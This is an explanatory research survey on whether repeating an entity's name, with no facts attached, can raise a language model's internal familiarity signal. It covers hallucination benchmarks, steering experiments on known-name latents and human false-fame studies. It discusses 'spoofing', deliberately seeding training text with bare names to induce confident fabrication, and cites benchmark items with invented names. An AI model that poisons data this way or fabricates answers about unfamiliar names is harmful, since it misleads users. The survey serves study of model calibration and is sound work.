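# Can repeated exposure make a language model act as if it knows an entity?

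## Recognising a name and knowing a fact about it

A language model asked about a person, a place or a book may answer correctly, say that it does not know, or make up something that sounds right. Which of these it does depends partly on how familiar the name is. Models have an internal signal that separates names they recognise from names they do not, and in the models where researchers have traced it, a strong signal suppresses a default "I don't know". People sometimes judge an unknown name famous only because they saw it the day before. If language models have a similar weakness, repeating a name often enough, without saying anything about whoever or whatever it refers to, could lead a model to answer questions it lacks the information to answer.

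An *entity* is any person, place, work, organisation or thing that a question can be about. *Exposure* is the number of times an entity's name has appeared in the model's training text or in the current conversation.

### Why models guess, and how they come to decline

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The model predicts each next word, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next word more likely. The resulting model is called a base model. The procedure does not mark sentences as true or false. A base model given the opening of a biography continues it with the kind of details biographies contain, including dates.

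Some of those dates will be wrong even if every training sentence is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived this by comparing writing with judging. Suppose someone uses the base model as a judge. The judge gets a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and accepts a statement whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of possible errors. Let V be the set of valid statements and err_judge the share of the pile that the judge gets wrong. The rate at which the model itself writes errors then satisfies

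$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where δ measures miscalibration and is usually small after pretraining. Birthdays are the clean case. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and if the training text never gives the date, the judge does little better than a coin toss. The bound then comes close to one.

As a rule of thumb, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule counts facts rather than names. A name can appear ten thousand times while the person's birthday appears once or never, and repeated exposure to the name alone doesn't teach the model the birthday.

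Base models do guess about subjects that do not exist. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia base models openings to continue, such as a list of 25 manga drawn by "Haru Tanemura", a made-up artist. None of the models abstained. Those with under a billion parameters mostly repeated themselves and fabricated about 15% of their entries, while larger ones fabricated more than 30%. The list format leaves little room to decline, so the lack of abstentions is weaker evidence than it seems, but the format does not easily explain why larger models fabricated more.

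Abstention, which here means declining to answer for lack of knowledge rather than for safety reasons, comes mostly from later training. Developers train the base model further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, and some of this training encourages the model to answer "I don't know". But Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure. How often a finished model abstains therefore depends on its developer's choices as well as on the facts it has learned.

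### Familiarity and knowledge as two quantities

When asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles, all wrong and all with the wrong year. But all three titles were about machine learning or algorithms, which is his field. The models had evidently learned something about the name, but not the title of his dissertation.

Some evaluations build this distinction into their scoring. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) ask models for a short overview of a real entity that must include three particular facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children. Their software first compares the reply with a description of the entity to see whether the model is talking about the right thing, and only then checks the three facts. The first check agreed with human judges 79% of the time and the second 88%, so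 recognition was scored less reliably than factual knowledge. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures how well models recognise people's names, but some of the models it tested never refuse and write a confident biography for anybody. Because such a model's willingness to answer is not evidence of recognition or knowledge, the paper gives credit for recognition only if the biography contains a fact that is true of the person.

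A small model helps to keep the two apart. Write F(e) for how familiar entity e is, and K(e, r) for the model's ability to recall the answer to question r about e, both running from 0 to 1. The simplest account of answering is a threshold τ:

$$\text{answer if } F(e) > \tau, \qquad \text{abstain otherwise.}$$

Whether the answer is *correct* depends on K(e, r), but the gate depends on F(e), which does not include the question r. This is a possible weakness because anything that raises familiarity can open the gate, whether or not there is a fact behind it. If the gate depended directly on K(e, r), repeating a bare name would have no effect. *Spoofing* is raising F without changing K, by accident or on purpose. *Fabrication* is the resulting specific answer, which rests on neither recalled facts nor supplied text.

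In this invented example, Maren Oskeld is a glass artist who rarely appears in the model's training text. The familiarity signal F for her name is 0.1, below the threshold of 0.5, and K for her birthplace is 0.01, read as a 1% chance of producing the right town. Asked a hundred times where she was born, the model abstains every time. Then three hundred web pages are added to the training text, each with her name in a long list and nothing else about her. F rises to 0.7 but K stays at 0.01, so the model now answers all hundred times and gets about 99 wrong. If the same pages had given her birthplace, F might have reached the same 0.7, but with K at 0.9 about ninety of the answers would be right.

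The sketch is too simple in at least one respect, because it uses the same threshold τ for every question. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) assembled 62,411 plausible terms and entities from pieces of real ones and kept only those with no exact match in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. On a subset of invented entities, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain on 9.0% of questions that asked whether the entity exists. When the question assumed that it exists, the rate was 14.3% for dates, 27.7% for places and 30.8% for what the name refers to. The names were the same throughout, so either the threshold changes with the question or some other signal also affects the decision. Replacing τ with τ(r) would account for the difference. Spoofing remains possible as long as F affects the decision.

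The threshold also varies between models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web access, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. A lower τ would produce this pattern even if F stayed the same for every name. The earlier *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but hallucinates facts slightly more. An experimenter therefore can't conclude that familiarity has changed just because a model answers or fabricates more.

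### What a demonstration has to show

A full case for spoofing by repetition has four links, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

1. Repetition raises the familiarity signal. This takes a measurement inside the model before and after the exposure, since a change in answers could have other causes.
2. The signal controls abstention. It is not enough that F tends to be high when the model answers. Changing F and nothing else has to change whether it answers.
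3. Knowledge does not rise with the signal. This is harder to arrange than it sounds, because text that repeats a name usually leaks something. A list of exhibitors at a glass fair in Bergen gives away Oskeld's trade and hints at a country.
4. The answer is fabricated and not copied. If a web page wrongly puts her birth in Turin and the model repeats that, the trouble is a bad source. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, draw the same line: output that agrees with the training text is no hallucination, even when it is false.

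A suitable control repeats names equally often with and without facts. An experimenter invents a set of similar-sounding names and assigns them to three groups at random, because some invented names sound more real than others. Names in the first group appear three hundred times with a fact attached, those in the second appear three hundred times without a fact, and those in the third never appear. If exposure drives answering, the model should stop abstaining on the second group about as much as on the first, and its answers about the second group should be wrong. If it keeps abstaining on the second group, then the facts caused the answering and repetition alone was harmless.

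Existing comparisons do not separate exposure to a name from knowledge of facts about it. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) builds matched pairs by taking a real factual question and replacing only its entity with a fictional one of the same type. This rules out wording as the cause of any difference, but the real and fictional names still differ in both exposure and knowledge. Jung and Gonen counted how often real names and terms occur in their corpus and found that models treat invented ones much like rare ones (at most 15 occurrences). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented and rare ones correlated at 0.78, compared with 0.31 for invented and common ones (at least 500 occurrences). Behaviour therefore changes with exposure, but text about common things also contains many facts about them, so knowledge could explain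 the change.

### Measuring fabrication about unknown names

Tests that use invented names are easy to score because any specific information a model gives about the named entity must be made up. The best-known is NonExistentRefusal, which uses two kinds of names and is a task in the HalluLens benchmark from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

The 8,000 *mixed* names combine words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. One example is the animal "Penapis lusitanica". A check against databases of species and drugs confirms that none of them exist. The 1,950 *generated* names belong to imaginary businesses, events and products. Two language models propose names and a third combines the proposals, because models often recognise that names they invented themselves are not real. A web search then removes any that exist.

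The test simply asks a model for information about the entity, and a second language model judges whether the reply treats the entity as real. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of questions on which the tested model fails to abstain. The judge agreed with human readers 95% of the time, but it cannot always tell why a model declined. For example, Gemma models refused every question about the invented medicines, apparently because they refuse questions about medicines in general, and the test counts these refusals as correct.

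Whether a hedged guess counts as a hallucination is a matter of convention. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) counts any specific value as a hallucination, even one that is prefaced with "I am not sure" or happens to be right. Abstentions can also contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 that looked clean and found that 17% contained false claims about something related.

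The table lists some 2025 results alongside October 2026 figures for Apertus 1.5, an openly released model in two sizes. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports abstention, so the table gives its rates as 100 minus the published number.

| Model | Source | False acceptance, mixed names | False acceptance, generated names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Bang and colleagues | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | Bang and colleagues | 65.9% | 18.7% |
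| Mistral 7B | Bang and colleagues | 94.7% | 78.0% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | *Apertus 1.5* | 61.8% | 12.9% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | *Apertus 1.5* | 71.0% | 12.1% |

Mixed names fool models more often than generated ones. This held for all 13 models in the 2025 study and for both sizes of Apertus 1.5. Familiar parts may make an unfamiliar name seem familiar, which would be a small-scale form of spoofing. But the two sets of names also differ in subject matter, which could also explain the result, since a two-part Latin name may pass for a species whatever its parts are.

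The 8B version of Apertus 1.5 falsely accepted generated names 12.9% of the time, down from 73.0% for its predecessor, but its hallucinations on short questions about real entities did not improve. Training can evidently teach a model to reject unfamiliar names without making it better at noticing when it lacks a fact about an entity whose name it recognises.

Other 2026 results on the task are worse. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) reports rates of 39.3% for LLaDA2.0-mini and 80.2% for Ling-mini-2.0. Nearly half of LLaDA's refusals used one stock phrase, and the paper leaves open whether its lower rate means that it is better at recognising what it does not know or just that it learned a habit of refusing in training.

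A tendency to refuse corresponds to a high τ in the sketch, and it can be detected by testing answerable questions as well. Llama 3.1 8B had a false acceptance rate of only 13.2%, averaged over the two kinds of name, but it also declined 83% of questions whose answers were in Wikipedia. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a model small enough to run on a phone. That model made up an answer to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as a nonexistent entity, and wrongly declined just 0.7% of 150 answerable ones.

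The figures for the strongest models of autumn 2026 come from a different kind of test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) uses hard questions about real subjects and defines its hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. These rates are not directly comparable with rates of false acceptance of invented names. They may be closer to results from the spoofed condition, since a model can be very familiar with the subject of a question and still lack the answer, but the test does not record how familiar each name was.

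## How recognition suppresses "I don't know"

If familiarity controls whether a model answers, that mechanism should be visible inside the model, and two research groups have looked for it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's small open Gemma 2 models, and a team at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku a few months later. Both found internal signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and both could change whether the model abstained by altering those signals. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the signals affect abstention less than it first seemed, at least at the strengths they normally reach. These studies all bear on the second link of the argument, that the signal controls abstention, but none tested the effect of repeating a name.

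### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Gemma 2 2B uses 2,304 numbers per token. Each of its 26 layers adds its output to these numbers, and researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. Components called attention heads copy information from one token to another, so by the middle of the model the list at "James" in "LeBron James" reflects the full name. If a model has a familiarity signal, the last token of the name is a good place to look for it.

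The individual numbers seldom have an obvious meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate, much simpler network that researchers train to re-express them. It has a large dictionary of directions, each of which is itself a list of 2,304 numbers, and it approximates the residual stream as a weighted sum of a few of them:

$$x \;\approx\; b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here x is the residual stream at one token, d_j is the jth direction, a_j(x) is the amount of that direction present in x, and b is a constant. The autoencoder computes a_j(x) by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adding a constant, and outputting zero unless the result exceeds a learned threshold. Its training penalises poor reconstruction and every non-zero a_j, so only a few are active at any one token. Researchers call the dictionary entries *latents*. The autoencoder gets no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards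 what each latent responds to.

The formula also suggests an experiment. If a sum of directions approximately rebuilds the model's state, then adding more of one direction should act like turning up that latent:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

This is *steering*, and α sets its strength. Steering shows what happens when the information in a model's activations changes, although a large α can push the model into states that no real input would produce. A successful *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations, shows only that the information is there.

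### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had Gemma 2 complete sentences about them, such as one that stops just before the name of a film's director. They counted an entity as *known* if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as *unknown* if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

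For each latent they then measured how often it was active on the last token of a known name and how often on the last token of an unknown one. The difference between the two is its separation score:

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

A latent active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown names would score 0.75, the difference between the two rates. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting unknown names. To find latents that work for any type of entity, the researchers ranked each one by its worst score across the four types. They also excluded latents active on more than 2% of random text.

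The best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The top-scoring known-name latent was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top-scoring unknown-name latent was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". A further check used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name latent was active on 53% of these titles and the known-name latent on 6%. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-name latent was active on 76% and the known-name latent on 13%.

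The predictability of the words explains little of the latents' activity, even though "Submarine" is easier to predict after "Yellow" than after "Turquoise". Ferrando and colleagues compared each latent's activity with the probability the model had given to the current token, across a large sample of web text, and found no correlation above 0.07.

The labels are less suited to studying spoofing. Dropping the entities with exactly one recalled attribute removes names that the model recognises but has few facts about, which are the cases where recognition exceeds knowledge. A player counts as known if the model recalls the birthplace and teams, even though a question about the birth date could still produce a fabrication. A name that the model had seen very often without learning anything about it would count as unknown, but few basketball players fit that description. Exposure and knowledge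 rise and fall together in this dataset, so the latents could be responding to either.

The latents also affect how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2, early attention heads gather the parts of a name into its last token, and later heads read attributes from that token and carry them to the position where the answer begins. For Kawhi Leonard, one of these later heads retrieves "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. The later heads attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name latent lowered their attention to the name, even when the model knew the entity. Steering with the known-name latent raised it, and the increase was larger than with a random latent in 10 of 10 comparisons for each of the two Gemma 2 models and in 7 of 10 for Llama.

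A spoofed name might therefore both suppress "I don't know" and direct the retrieval heads to a token with no relevant fact to retrieve. A reasonable guess is that they would retrieve attributes typical of similar names, though this is uncertain.

### Why the asymmetry in steering matters

For the steering experiments, Ferrando and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2, whose training data included examples that encourage it to decline to answer. The autoencoders had been trained only on activations from the base model. If their latents still controlled abstention in the chat version, later training had probably attached a new behaviour to a signal the base model already had.

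The researchers asked the model 100 questions about unknown entities. They added the chosen direction at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message, with α between 400 and 550, about twice the length (norm) of the residual stream. They counted a reply as an abstention if it contained a stock phrase about lacking information or access to data.

Steering Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-name latent made it abstain on almost every question. Steering with the known-name latent reduced abstention only slightly. When the researchers edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction, the model abstained much less often.

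Spoofing depends on the known-name effect because it has to remove abstentions. Steering with the unknown-name latent adds abstentions, so that result provides little evidence about the known-name effect.

The result may be weak because there was little abstention to remove. In a later rerun with 400 questions of the same kind, Gemma 2 2B without steering abstained on only about a third and answered most of the rest. But this explanation does not fit Llama 3.1 8B, which abstained on most questions about unknown names. Steering it with its known-name latent did not reduce abstention at all.

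A better explanation may be that "known" and "unknown" are separate directions, not two ends of one scale. Adding more of the known-name direction leaves the unknown-name latent active, and that latent may still promote abstention. The weight-editing experiment fits this explanation, since suppressing the unknown-name direction reduced abstention. Repetition could plausibly strengthen the known-name latent and weaken the unknown-name one, but editing every weight matrix in a model is drastic, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much ordinary exposure would change either latent.

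Steering sometimes has the effect that spoofing requires. Gemma normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, but made up an answer when steered with the known-name latent. Other examples show that steering is imprecise. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model made up the answer Berlin. With α at 200, it said it lacked real-time information, and at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, though he comes from a dataset of basketball players.

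### The default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate part of the model's computation with 30 million features, which play the same role as latents. For a given prompt, they could trace which features raised or lowered others as the model predicted the next word. They then checked the resulting diagram by turning features up or down in the real model.

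Their test case was Michael Batkin, a name the model has no information about. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continued with pickleball. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The name is the same in both cases, so something about the chat format brings in the abstention. Lindsey and colleagues traced it as follows:

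1. Features that are active in almost any chat with a user activate a group of "can't answer" features. Declining is therefore the default, before the model has processed anything specific about the question.
2. The pieces of the name, together with a general feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. If the name is familiar, as with Michael Jordan, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
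4. These inhibit the "can't answer" group. Other features that promote an answer, such as the name of a sport, then determine the output.

A rough formula shows how this relates to the gate. Let b be the push towards declining that comes from the chat format, U(e) the push from the unknown-name features, and F(e) the activity of the known-entity features, with w as the strength of their inhibition. The "can't answer" activity is then roughly

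$$C(e) = b + U(e) - w\,F(e),$$

and the model abstains when C(e) is high enough. In plain text completion b is close to zero, which would explain the pickleball. In a chat b is large, and F has to cancel it before the model gives an answer.

The interventions mostly support this account. When the researchers turned up the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned the same features down on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make it decline to answer about Jordan.

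This is nearly the reverse of the Gemma result. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name latent could make the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player, while the known-name latent had little effect. In Haiku, the known-answer features changed the model's response, but the unknown-name features did not. The Haiku result makes spoofing look more feasible, but it rests on a handful of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues also report that they needed intervention strengths far above the features' normal activity, which they take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

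Factors other than familiarity also change C. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Haiku responded "I don't know" when asked for the square root of 27 if it was instructed to play a preschool student, but answered correctly without that instruction. Features for speaking as a child and a feature for hard problems both strengthened the "I don't know" response. This preliminary result comes from a single prompt, but it suggests one way the threshold could vary between questions about the same name.

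### A familiar name with the asked fact missing

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to name one paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. It replied that it could not confidently name one. The unknown-name and "can't answer" features were active, and the known-answer features were not. When the researchers turned up the known-answer features, the model made up a paper, and the effect grew stronger as they increased the activation.

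When asked the same question about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not co-write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were also active, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers heavily suppressed these known-entity and known-answer features, the "can't answer" features recovered and the model eventually declined to answer.

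F(Karpathy) was high enough to open the gate, while K(Karpathy, paper) was low. The model gave the wrong answer without being steered, so this example is better evidence than the Batkin intervention that the gap between recognition and knowledge causes errors in practice. It also casts doubt on the label "known answer", because a feature that tracked whether the model could recall this particular fact should have stayed off.

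This case still doesn't demonstrate spoofing by repetition. Karpathy's name appears in training text alongside many facts about him, and the model had evidently learned some of them, since it picked a paper from his field. His fame increased the model's knowledge of him as well as its familiarity with his name, but the model didn't learn the fact in question. Lindsey and colleagues treat the title as a plausible guess, but the model may instead have copied an error from a web page that credits him with the paper.

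Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, goes further and describes the circuit misfiring when Claude recognises a name "but doesn't know anything else about that person". Maren Oskeld, the invented glass artist whose name appears in three hundred lists, would be an example. The Karpathy prompt doesn't establish that this happens, because Haiku had other information about Karpathy.

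### What happens at natural strengths

Both groups changed behaviour by pushing signals well beyond their usual values. Repetition can presumably only move a signal within the range that real names produce, so a fair test must stay within it. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) reports such a test on the two latents from Gemma 2 2B.

Che and Li first replicated the original steering effect on 400 questions about unknown names, where steering raised abstention from 33% to 79%. They used a language model as judge, which counted any reply containing a real answer as an answer. With the original method of counting stock phrases, the steered figure would have been 92%.

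Steering with α = 400 takes a typical reading of the unknown-name latent to about 118, nearly four times the highest value on any unedited question. On those questions, the median reading was 4.8 and the maximum was 31.7. Each unit added along the latent's direction raises its reading by about 0.28, so α = 400 adds roughly 113.

On 400 new questions, Che and Li set the latent only at the last token of the name. The model abstained 37.0% of the time with no edit and 38.5% with the latent at 15.5, a high but natural value. That difference is small enough to be chance. Setting the latent to an extreme value, 118, raised abstention to 49.0%. This increase of 12 percentage points is much smaller than the 46 in the repeat of the original experiment, so much of the original effect probably came from also steering the tokens after the name.

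In a second test, Che and Li paired questions about known entities with questions of the same type about unknown ones. The gap in abstention between them was 28 points for Gemma and 45 for Llama 3.1 8B. They then copied a signal's value from one question in a pair into the other. Giving an unknown name the value of a known one is the closest this literature comes to spoofing at a realistic strength.

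Besides the two latents, they tried a simpler signal in each model, the average residual stream for known names minus the average for unknown names. To check that the method can detect large effects, they also tested a set of features for singular and plural in a small Pythia model, where the behaviour was the choice of verb form.

| Signal | Model | Known name given the unknown value: share of the gap reproduced | Unknown name given the known value: share of the gap removed |
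|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name latent | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name latent | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Difference of averages | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Difference of averages | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| Singular/plural features (check) | Pythia 70M | 95% | 95% |

None of the four results for the latents is distinguishable from zero. So although the published latents work well for forcing Gemma to abstain, they don't explain well why it normally abstains.

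The direction given by the difference of averages worked better in Gemma 2. Setting unknown names to the known names' value along this direction removed 61% of the gap in abstention, or about 17 percentage points, without using extreme values. This is probably the best evidence from Gemma 2 that making a name look familiar can stop the model from declining to answer. But the known and unknown names differ in both how often the model saw them and what it knows about them, so the direction mixes the two, and repetition alone might change only a small part of it.

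Llama's pattern is odder, because making a known name look unknown reproduced nearly all of the abstention, while making an unknown name look known removed almost none. Che and Li suggest that later parts of the model may compensate for the edit. Taken at face value, the result suggests that spoofing would be harder in Llama, because one misleading signal would not be enough to stop the model from abstaining. But real exposure during training would change how the model processes the name in many layers at once, which an edit to one token in one layer can't imitate.

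Che and Li also compared two names for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Across 500 pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11 percentage points. Copying the entire residual stream from the common name to the rare one recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the known-name latent's value recovered none. The latent therefore carries none of whatever at that token makes the common name easier to answer about. The comparison is also a reason for caution about K, because the same fact can be easier or harder to recall depending on which name the question uses. A rise in correct answers after exposure need not mean that the model has learned a new fact.

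### Other models and other signals

A model can distinguish real names from invented ones very well and still answer questions about the invented ones. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about real things and 50 about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two sets perfectly (an AUROC of 1, where 0.5 is chance). Yet the model fabricated answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

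Changing the signal did not fix this. One sparse-autoencoder feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to fifty times left abstention unchanged. Adding the average difference between invented and real names even made the model abstain less, the opposite of what we would expect if the signal were a simple gate. However, the amplified feature is in layer 22, while the unknown-name latent that works for steering is in layer 15. The choice between answering and declining may be largely fixed by layer 22, so the two results don't strictly conflict. "Norlandia" is also easy to spot as invented, and a detector that works on such names may be responding more to how they sound than to how often the model has seen them.

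Galeone and colleagues also measured the angle between a direction for detecting invented names and a direction that promotes words of refusal. The two were nearly perpendicular in all four models they examined, at 78 to 83 degrees, but the models behaved very differently. Llama 3.2 1B declined every question about an invented thing, Qwen 2.5 1.5B declined about 40%, and Gemma mostly fabricated answers. Evidently, a model can have a familiarity signal that later training has barely connected to abstention. Raising the signal in such a model would change little because the model already answers questions about unfamiliar things, so spoofing is mainly a risk for models that abstain well.

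Vicentino's 2026 workshop paper, *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, reported finding the latents again in Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model with over ten times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B. The best latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81, and the signal again peaked in the middle layers. A plain probe reached 0.89, but the difference was within statistical error. According to Che and Li's summary of the steering results, changing a single feature did not make the model better at matching its answers to its knowledge, and removing several together increased hallucination. This resembles the weight-editing result in Gemma 2, where abstention also broke down once part of the signal was removed.

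Steering towards "familiar" has worked much better in one newer model, Gemma-4-12B. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports that it cut abstention on unknown names from 73% to zero.

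## How repetition misleads people about what they know

None of those experiments repeated a name to see whether repetition alone would change a model's answers. Psychologists began running that kind of experiment on people in the 1980s. Some found that reading an unknown name once can make it seem famous a day later. Others studied a question closer to this report's and found that people judge whether they know an answer partly by how familiar the question looks. The researchers had no equivalent of a probe, so they inferred familiarity from participants' choices.

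### The false fame effect

In an experiment by Jacoby, Kelley, Brown and Jasechko (1989), people read aloud a list of nonfamous names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, as a pronunciation exercise. They then judged whether each name on a second list was famous, some immediately and others the next day. The second list mixed the old names with new nonfamous names and the names of moderately famous people. The experimenters reminded participants that nobody on the first list was famous, so anyone who remembered reading a name there could rule it out.

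*Intentional Forgetting Can Increase, Not Decrease, Residual Influences of To-Be-Forgotten Information* (Bjork and Bjork, 2003) reports that people tested immediately called 12% of the nonfamous names they had seen on a list famous, compared with 21% of new nonfamous names, so remembering the list helped them. People tested after 24 hours called 16% of the old names famous and 8% of the new ones. This later result shows the *false fame effect*, the tendency to judge an unknown name famous because one has seen it before.

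The original paper describes such names as becoming famous overnight, which slightly overstates the result. The rate for old names was only four points higher on the second day, and the rate for new names was 13 points lower, perhaps because the second group was more cautious about calling anything famous. Better evidence comes from the comparison within the second group, where a single reading doubled the rate.

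In *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989) produced the same reversal as a day's delay, but within a single session, by distracting people. Their students read aloud names that each appeared on screen for two seconds. Some also had to listen to a stream of digits and press a key whenever they heard three odd numbers in a row. In the second of three experiments, every name on the reading list was nonfamous, and the students knew this before the fame test. Those who had read with full attention were less likely to call a name from the list famous than a new one, while distracted readers were more likely to. In the third experiment, students were distracted during the fame test instead, with much the same result.

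| Experiment | Condition | Old nonfamous names called famous | New nonfamous names called famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacoby, Kelley, Brown and Jasechko | Tested at once | 12% | 21% |
| Jacoby, Kelley, Brown and Jasechko | Tested after 24 hours | 16% | 8% |
| Jacoby and colleagues, second experiment | Full attention while reading | 19% | 31% |
| Jacoby and colleagues, second experiment | Distracted while reading | 27% | 17% |
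| Jacoby and colleagues, third experiment | Full attention during fame test | 13% | 18% |
| Jacoby and colleagues, third experiment | Distracted during fame test | 28% | 14% |
| Bjork and Bjork | Told to remember the names | 36% | 19% |
| Bjork and Bjork | Told to forget the names | 52% | 21% |

Did distraction weaken familiarity as well as memory for the list? In the second experiment, students who had read with full attention later recognised 63% of the old names, and distracted readers recognised 30%. If people never call a name famous once they recognise it from the list, then every mistake comes from the names they failed to recognise:

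$$P(\text{famous} \mid \text{not recognised}) = \frac{P(\text{famous})}{1 - P(\text{recognised})}$$

For old names, this correction gives 0.19/0.37, or 51%, with full attention and 0.27/0.70, or 39%, with distraction. For new names, it gives 31% and 19%. Reading a name therefore added 20 percentage points in both groups, which suggests that distraction removed the memory of the source but did not affect familiarity. The recognition rates are estimates because they come from a test given after the fame test, but an error would affect this comparison only if it differed between the groups.

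The third experiment has its own weakness, because the researchers excluded eleven people, more than a third of the distracted group, for missing too many of the digit sequences. The excluded people's fame judgements looked like those of people with full attention, perhaps because they had kept checking their memory for the names and neglected the digits.

### When remembering the source helps

In the first experiment by Jacoby and colleagues, by contrast, half the names on the reading list were famous and half were not. The 64 students knew this, so remembering a name from the list was no clue to its fame. Under these conditions, full attention gave no protection. Students in both groups called 25% of the nonfamous names they had read famous, compared with 13% or 14% of the new nonfamous names, even though those with full attention were much better at recognising which names they had read.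 Evidently, remembering why a name is familiar helps only if it gives a reason to discount that familiarity.

Reading a name also raised "famous" judgements for people who really were famous, from about 51% to 66%. It made students more willing to say "famous" without making them better at telling famous names from nonfamous ones, so in the terms of the earlier sketch, F rose but K did not. The nonfamous names gained nearly as much as the famous ones, although the students had presumably never come across them before the experiment, so exposure can apparently create familiarity with a name as well as refresh it.

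Bjork and Bjork made it harder for people to recall where they had seen a name by asking them to forget the list it came from. Their 48 students first studied a list of nonfamous names. The experimenter told half of them that the list was a mistake and they should forget it, and told the rest to keep remembering it. All the students then studied a list of slightly famous names. In the fame test, students told to forget the first list called 52% of its names famous, but only 42% of the famous names they had not studied.

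Earlier research found that telling people to forget a list makes its items harder to recall but hardly affects whether people recognise them. These students could probably tell that they had seen a name before but not which list it came from, and one of the lists was full of famous names. This may also explain why even the students who had tried to remember the names showed a false fame effect within minutes.

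These findings support the first link in the argument, that repetition raises familiarity. They are weaker evidence that familiarity leads people to answer questions about a person. The researchers chose famous people whose names students would recognise without being able to say what they had done. Jacoby and colleagues also told participants that they would not be asked for this information, which encouraged them to rely on familiarity. Someone who calls Sebastian Weisdorf famous might still decline to say where he was born.

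### Mistaking ease for fame

The usual explanation of false fame starts with *processing fluency*, the ease with which something is perceived or read. A name is slightly easier to read the second time. People notice this ease without knowing its cause, and they attribute it to whatever the task makes plausible. When asked to judge fame, they take the ease as a sign that the name is famous, unless they remember reading the name earlier and can discount the ease for that reason.

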